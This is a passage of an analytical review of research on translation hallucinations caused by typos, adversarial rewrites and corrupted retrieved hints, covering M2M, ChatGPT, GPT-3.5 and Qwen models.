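The reward encourages the rewriter to preserve the meaning but does not force it to. A rewrite loses 0.8 points if its similarity to the original falls below a threshold, but it gains more than that by lowering the estimated translation quality by an additional 0.17 on the 0-to-1 scale. After too much training, the rewriter turned two sentences about Guinness into "High-five" repeated seven times. Zogaj and colleagues therefore used an earlier version of the rewriter, which produced "This'll be the year Guinness gets its mojo whacked. Raise a glass to that!"

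With this version, the average quality estimate fell from 0.63 to 0.48 on the training texts and from 0.74 to 0.54 on unseen texts. Ten native speakers of German also rated translations into German, which was not used in training. Their average translation quality rating fell from 56.5 to 41.3 out of 100, while grammaticality fell only from 69.8 to 67.1 and naturalness from 67.1 to 60.0. This is better evidence of real difficulty than the first paper offers, because the English texts stayed much closer to normal.

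Zogaj and colleagues also trained a rewriter on a version of Sentinel instead of on translations. Its rewrites lowered Sentinel's score, but their estimated translation quality was slightly higher than that of the original texts, at 0.66. This is another reason to doubt that Kalikman and colleagues' search lowered xCOMET only by finding constructions that are hard to translate.

Neither paper counts hallucinations. Zogaj and colleagues report only scores and ratings, so a drop of 15 points could mean that most translations became somewhat worse or that about a quarter of them became worthless. Kalikman and colleagues print six faulty translations by NLLB. One renders "a sorry investment" as an investment that initially seemed like a failure, which the paper describes as hallucinating an explanatory phrase. Another omits a whole sentence about a woman laughing as she took a video. The researchers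 suspect that the altered words produced such unusual encoder vectors that the decoder's attention skipped the passage, but they did not measure this. All six outputs still translate most of the source, so none is a detached hallucination.

The two-threshold test could not reliably find detached hallucinations in these texts, because a correct translation of a heavily rewritten text can have almost nothing in common with the translation of the original. However, Kalikman and colleagues have released 700 altered texts, so bilingual readers could compare each altered text directly with its translation.

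## Do large multilingual models and language models still show it?

Large models still hallucinated under perturbation in 2023, but rarely. The best evidence comes from Guerreiro and colleagues, who tested five models that translate into many languages. Later studies found that typos reduce translation quality much less in language models than in older translation models, but they report average scores, which can hide rare hallucinations. No published study appears to have applied the two-threshold test to the leading models of 2026.

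### The 2023 baseline

Guerreiro and colleagues used five models to translate English Wikipedia sentences into 31 languages. Three belong to M2M-100, a family of translation models trained on 7.5 billion sentence pairs in 100 languages, and have 418 million, 1.2 billion and 12 billion parameters. The fourth, SMaLL100, has 330 million parameters and was distilled from the largest M2M-100 model with equal amounts of data for every language pair. The fifth is ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo), a general language model prompted to translate.

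The researchers made three kinds of change to each sentence. They misspelled words by changing each character with a probability of 1 percent, added a punctuation mark or one of the 50 most frequent tokens to the start, or capitalized the first letter of at least one word. The table shows the share of perturbed sentences that led to a hallucination, grouped by how much training data exists for the target language. The numbers in parentheses are estimated cases.

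| Model | Low-resource (7 languages) | Mid-resource (19 languages) | High-resource (5 languages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMaLL100 | 0.213% (18) | 0.009% (2) | 0.017% (1) |
| M2M, 418 million | 0.261% (22) | 0.140% (32) | 0% (0) |
| M2M, 1.2 billion | 0.083% (7) | 0.035% (8) | 0% (0) |
| M2M, 12 billion | 0.296% (25) | 0.017% (4) | 0% (0) |
| ChatGPT | 0.059% (5) | 0.183% (42) | 0% (0) |

The paper gives rates rather than the number of cases, but the numbers can be worked out from its appendix. The test set had 2,009 sentences. Since the sample size was the same for every language, the researchers presumably kept 20 percent of the full set, or about 402 sentences. Three perturbations of each sentence would make 1,206 trials per language. Multiplying each rate by 1,206 gives very nearly a whole number, which supports this reconstruction.

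ChatGPT's median rate was 0.08 percent for both low-resource and mid-resource languages, so the typical language in each group had one hallucination in 1,206 trials. The averages depend heavily on a few languages. All 18 of SMaLL100's low-resource cases came from two languages. The largest M2M model had 25 cases in four languages, and its median implies that one language had a single case and the other three had 24 in total. One of those three was probably Asturian, for which Guerreiro and colleagues report unusually high rates in both models.

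With so few cases, most differences between the models are uncertain. Guerreiro and colleagues point out that SMaLL100 hallucinated less than the much larger model it learned from, and suggest that balanced training data may have helped. But in low-resource languages the difference is 18 cases against 25, which a few fragile sentences in one language could produce. Size had no consistent effect in the M2M family. Larger models had fewer cases in mid-resource languages, but the largest model had the most in low-resource languages.

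The rates are also not obviously lower than those of small models. Raunak and colleagues found a rate of about 0.09 percent per trial for random training sentences, and the largest M2M model hallucinated in 29 of 37,386 trials, or 0.08 percent. The clearest sign of progress is in the high-resource languages, which include German, French and Spanish. At a rate of 0.09 percent, each model should have produced about five hallucinations in the 6,030 trials for these languages, but four models produced none and SMaLL100 produced one. However, the two studies used different perturbations and thresholds, and Guerreiro and colleagues kept only sentences that all of their models translated well.

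Natural hallucinations were a much larger problem for the same M2M models. Guerreiro and colleagues tested 16 translation directions between English and low-resource languages and 38 between English and mid-resource ones. The three models hallucinated on 11 to 15 percent of unaltered sentences in the average low-resource direction, but on less than 0.3 percent in the average mid-resource one. The perturbation test leaves out most of these failures because it only includes sentences that the model translates well before they are perturbed.

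### Does the quality of the original translation matter?

The very weak correlation that Guerreiro and colleagues found between the quality of the original translation and hallucination after a perturbation ranged from −0.02 to −0.05 for the four dedicated translation models. However, a correlation with such a rare event has to be close to zero. If hallucinations occur in a proportion p of trials, and the original translations in those trials differ from the others by d standard deviations, the correlation is approximately

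r = d √(p(1 − p))

For the largest M2M model, p is 29/37,386, so its square root is about 0.028. If the researchers calculated the correlation over these trials, a value of −0.02 means the original translations of the affected sentences scored roughly 0.7 standard deviations lower than the rest. The same calculation gives about 1.3 to 1.5 standard deviations for the other three models.

Part of this difference may reflect differences between languages, because languages with little training data tend to have both lower scores and more hallucinations. Even so, the weak correlation is poor evidence that difficult sentences are no more fragile than easy ones, so it does little to rule out difficulty as an explanation for the link between memorization and hallucination.

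### How ChatGPT's failures differed

ChatGPT had fewer hallucinations than any other model in low-resource languages but more than any other in mid-resource ones. Guerreiro and colleagues do not explain this pattern. ChatGPT never repeated characters after a perturbation, as the dedicated translation models often did. When it failed, it mostly used the wrong language, added extra text or did not translate.

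One source sentence said that sharks rarely attack "humams" and that "Mosb" sharks are scared of people. ChatGPT responded in Lithuanian that the phrase needed to be translated from English into Lithuanian, then quoted the English text with both typos corrected. It had evidently recognized the misspelled words but seems to have translated the instructions in its prompt instead of the sentence, which is a different failure from losing the meaning of the source.

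In another case, the researchers added the word "it" to the start of a sentence about the history of Luxembourg. ChatGPT replied in Vietnamese that the sentence was in English, so it could not be translated into Vietnamese. Such replies count as hallucinations in this test because they share almost nothing with the correct translation, but a user would notice the failure at once. The Croatian sentence about the Spartacist Alliance is more dangerous because it looks like a translation.

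In the published version of the study, Guerreiro and colleagues had annotators check 223 flagged outputs in ten languages, more than half of all the cases. The annotators confirmed that 194 (87 percent) contained content unrelated to the source, while 19 had other errors and 10 were correct translations. These figures do not show how often language models produced fluent false translations, because they combine the models and because a refusal also contains text unrelated to the source.

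The published version also adds GPT-4, which hallucinated in fewer languages than the other models. On test sets from 2022, newer than its training data, GPT-4 had no hallucinations under perturbation in any language pair. ChatGPT had some, including a reply that its "language module" could not translate English into Russian. The researchers also tested whether the language models could reproduce the Wikipedia test sentences from memory. They extracted at most two translations per language, about 1 in 1,000, so exposure to the test set probably had little effect on the results.

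### Why the original sentence needs resampling too

Guerreiro and colleagues found that almost all of the language models' hallucinations disappeared when they sampled more translations. They suggest these failures may have been "bad luck" during generation. If so, the perturbations may not have caused them.

The M2M models used beam search, which normally gives the same translation for the same source sentence, so if the translation changes after a perturbation, the perturbation must have caused the change. ChatGPT, however, sampled its output, so when a good translation is followed by a bad one after a perturbation, the cause may be the sampling instead.

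Suppose ChatGPT fails on 0.2 percent of runs whether or not the source is perturbed. In one language, 1,206 trials would then produce about 2.4 failures. Nearly all of them would count as hallucinations under perturbation even though the perturbations had no effect, because the first translation of the original sentence was usually good. ChatGPT's measured rate for mid-resource languages was 0.183 percent, so a failure rate of this size on unaltered sentences would be enough to explain all 42 cases.

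To rule this out, researchers need to translate the original sentence as many times as the perturbed one and compare the failure rates. They should not count the two runs used to select the sentence, because they chose it for having a good first run and a bad second one. The table shows three invented results for a flagged sentence.

| Failures in 200 new runs of the original | Failures in 200 new runs of the perturbed sentence | Interpretation |
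|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | The flagged output was probably bad luck |
| 1 | 60 | The perturbation makes failure much more likely |
| 50 | 60 | The sentence was unreliable before the perturbation |

Resampling only the perturbed sentence cannot separate these explanations. If a perturbation raises the chance of failure from 0.1 to 5 percent, a new run will still give a good translation 95 percent of the time. The hallucination will then seem to have disappeared, even though the perturbation made it 50 times as likely. So the fact that almost all cases were reversible shows that the models could usually translate the perturbed sentences, but it doesn't show that the perturbations were harmless.

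Guerreiro and colleagues describe resampling the hallucinated translations but do not mention translating the original sentences repeatedly. Their ChatGPT rates are therefore best read as the share of perturbed sentences on which the model failed, which may include failures the perturbation did not cause. Some newer tools make it easier to check for such failures. *perturber* (2026) describes a service that creates perturbed text for testing language models and includes the unchanged text for comparison. Researchers would still have to run the unchanged text repeatedly if the model samples its output.

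### Typos and average translation quality

Language models now handle typos much better than older translation models. *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?* (Peters and Martins, 2024) compared four kinds of system. OPUS models are small Transformers that each translate in one direction. NLLB is a multilingual translation model with 3.3 billion parameters. Tower is a 7-billion-parameter language model specially trained for translation. GPT-3.5 is a later version of the ChatGPT model that Guerreiro and colleagues tested.

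The researchers put a typo in 10 to 100 percent of the words and measured quality with COMET, a learned score that compares a translation with the source and a human translation. They then fitted a straight line to the losses. Its slope estimates how many COMET points a model would lose if every word had a typo. The table gives the results for English–French.

| System | COMET without typos | Swapped letters | Missing letter | Doubled letter | Neighboring key |
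|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 87.7 | −71.0 | −64.3 | −47.4 | −73.4 |
| NLLB | 88.1 | −21.8 | −21.6 | −3.6 | −25.1 |
| Tower | 88.8 | −18.7 | −18.6 | −2.9 | −27.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.8 | −4.5 | −7.3 | −1.3 | −8.2 |

The systems scored within about one point of each other on clean text, but swapping letters lowered OPUS's score 16 times as much as GPT-3.5's. GPT-3.5 was less robust to swaps in Korean source sentences, which lowered its score by 20.9 points, compared with 3.8 to 6.8 points in the other seven directions.

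Neither size nor multilingual training fully explains the improvement. The M2M model with 1.2 billion parameters lost nearly as much as OPUS, while an NLLB model of similar size did about as well as the larger NLLB. Multilingual training can still help in some cases. *Is Robustness Transferable across Languages in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation?* (2023) reports that robustness to noise can carry over from one language to another.

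Word splitting is not the whole explanation either. Keyboard errors raised the average number of pieces per English word from 1.25 to 2.71 for OPUS and from 1.24 to 2.23 for GPT-3.5, but GPT-3.5's translations hardly suffered. It must be better at recovering the intended words from unusual pieces.

Peters and Martins also translated social media posts both as written and after manual correction, which is close to a perturbation test with real errors. For English–German, OPUS's translations of the uncorrected posts scored 6.5 points lower on an automatic quality estimate than its translations of the corrected ones. The drop was 2.7 points for NLLB, 1.7 for Tower and 1.2 for GPT-3.5.

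Correcting the source before translation can help weaker models. When at least half of the words had typos, a neural spelling corrector improved OPUS by more than 40 COMET points, but it made GPT-3.5 slightly worse. On another set of social media posts, correction lowered the scores of all four systems, probably because the posts had few spelling errors and the corrector introduced new ones.

### What an average can hide

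A small average loss does not rule out hallucinations. Suppose a perturbation makes 0.183 percent of translations collapse, which is ChatGPT's rate for mid-resource languages, and each collapsed translation loses 60 COMET points. The average would fall by only 0.11 points, too little to notice in these experiments. GPT-3.5 could therefore be the most robust of the four systems on average and still hallucinate on a few perturbed sentences.

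A large average loss does not prove that a model hallucinates, either. The M2M model with 1.2 billion parameters was nearly as sensitive to typos as OPUS, but Guerreiro and colleagues found only about 15 hallucinations in its 37,386 trials. Their perturbations were much lighter, so the results do not conflict, but they do show that average loss is a poor predictor of hallucinations.

Fluency is a poor indicator of the damage. Peters and Martins found that NLLB and GPT-3.5 kept producing fluent English from French sentences even as more letters were swapped, although NLLB's French-to-English slope was about −21 points.

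*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also reports average scores. It tested 18 open language models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families, with roughly 1 to 13 billion parameters, on several tasks including translation. The typos were generated from each language's keyboard layout and put in the sentences but not in the instructions, so the results do not apply to misspelled instructions.

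For a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters, the average translation score fell from 35.4 to 29.7 as the share of words with realistic typos rose from 10 to 70 percent. With random typos that ignored the keyboard layout, it fell from 35.5 to 24.2. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models translate text with realistic typos better because their training data contains similar ones. If so, tests with arbitrary character changes may exaggerate the danger of ordinary typing errors.

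The Gemma models were more robust when translating from English than into English. Guerreiro and colleagues tested perturbations only in translation from English, so the low rates they found may not apply to language models translating into English. Zhao and colleagues also found that adding more example translations to the prompt did little to reduce the damage from typos.

Other recent work on typos covers different tasks. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), for example, compares the effects of misspellings and fillers such as "um" and "you know" on reasoning. Fillers make a prompt longer without damaging any of its words, so the same comparison in translation would help separate the effect of an extra token from that of an unfamiliar one.

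### Noise in retrieved context

Some translation systems search for background information, such as the meaning of an idiom, and add it to the language model's prompt. To test what happens when this information is wrong, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing the Cracks*, replaced the correct meaning of an idiom with four kinds of corrupted hint and left the source sentences unchanged.

For a Finnish idiom that means "down the drain", the corrupted hints were "drain the down", the literal translation "to Kankkula's well", the altered literal translation "to Kankkula's house", and the opposite meaning, "to good use". The researchers used 200 sentences in each of ten translation directions. A language model rated how well each translation conveyed the idiom, from 0 (completely unfaithful) to 3 (perfectly faithful), and its ratings agreed well with human judgments in three languages.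 The table shows average ratings for two models, one of which can run with or without written reasoning.

| Hint in the prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B without reasoning | Qwen3-8B with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Correct meaning | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Correct meaning, words reordered | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Literal translation | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Altered literal translation | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
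| Opposite meaning | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Reordering the words hardly affected the language models' translations, but a hint with the opposite meaning made them worse than no hint. This differs from the classic effect, in which a change that hardly affects the meaning can ruin the translation.

Reasoning made the problem worse. Sun and colleagues found that the reasoning text often contradicted the false hint, but the final translation still followed the hint. The models' attention weights were also higher on the hint and lower on the source idiom, although these weights are an uncertain guide to what influences an output. In one model, confidence in the translated idiom rose when the hint was wrong.

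COMET largely missed these errors. Qwen2.5-7B's average score was 65.3 without a hint and 66.4 when the hint gave the opposite meaning, even though the idiom ratings fell by a third. A translation can convey most of a sentence correctly and still reverse the meaning of its idiom, so most of these errors are probably not detached hallucinations. They also do not meet the definition of hallucination under perturbation, because the source sentence was unchanged.

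Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on examples that paired false hints with correct translations, and the model learned to rely less on hints in general, including useful ones. For French–English, its rating with an opposite hint rose from 0.7 to 1.8, but its rating with a correct hint fell from 2.5 to 2.2.

### The evidence on newer models

Language-model translators still hallucinate on ordinary text, and some of the apparent triggers resemble perturbations. A manual analysis in *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) suggests that quotation marks, web addresses, online handles and words in capitals tend to trigger hallucinations. Researchers could test this by removing one of these features and retranslating the sentence.

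Whether a sentence causes a hallucination also depends on the target language. In that study, 2,178 English sentences led to hallucinations in Chinese, but only 5 to 19 of them also did so in any other target language. A perturbation that is harmless in one translation direction could therefore cause a hallucination in another. Many of the outputs were repetitive, unlike ChatGPT's failures, so language models differ in this respect.

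Low hallucination rates on existing tests may also be misleading. According to Slator's *Alibaba Flags Hallucination Risks in Multilingual AI Translation*, researchers at Alibaba warned in October 2025 that leading language models still hallucinated frequently in translation. They argued that many models have hallucination rates near zero on existing benchmarks because the benchmarks are too easy. Their warning was about translation hallucinations in general, not specifically those that follow a perturbation.

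The version of GPT-4 from the first half of 2023 seems to be the most recent leading model with published results from the two-threshold test. The 2026 experiments with adversarial texts included a newer model, Gemini 3 Flash, but measured average quality instead of counting hallucinations. Current models may well be more robust than GPT-4 was, but that is an inference from their general progress and from the typo studies.

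A new test would need to be large. If a model produced no hallucinations in 37,386 independent trials, the number per model in the 2023 preprint, its true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 12,500, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, a service that translated a million slightly misspelled sentences a day would produce about 80 hallucinations a day.
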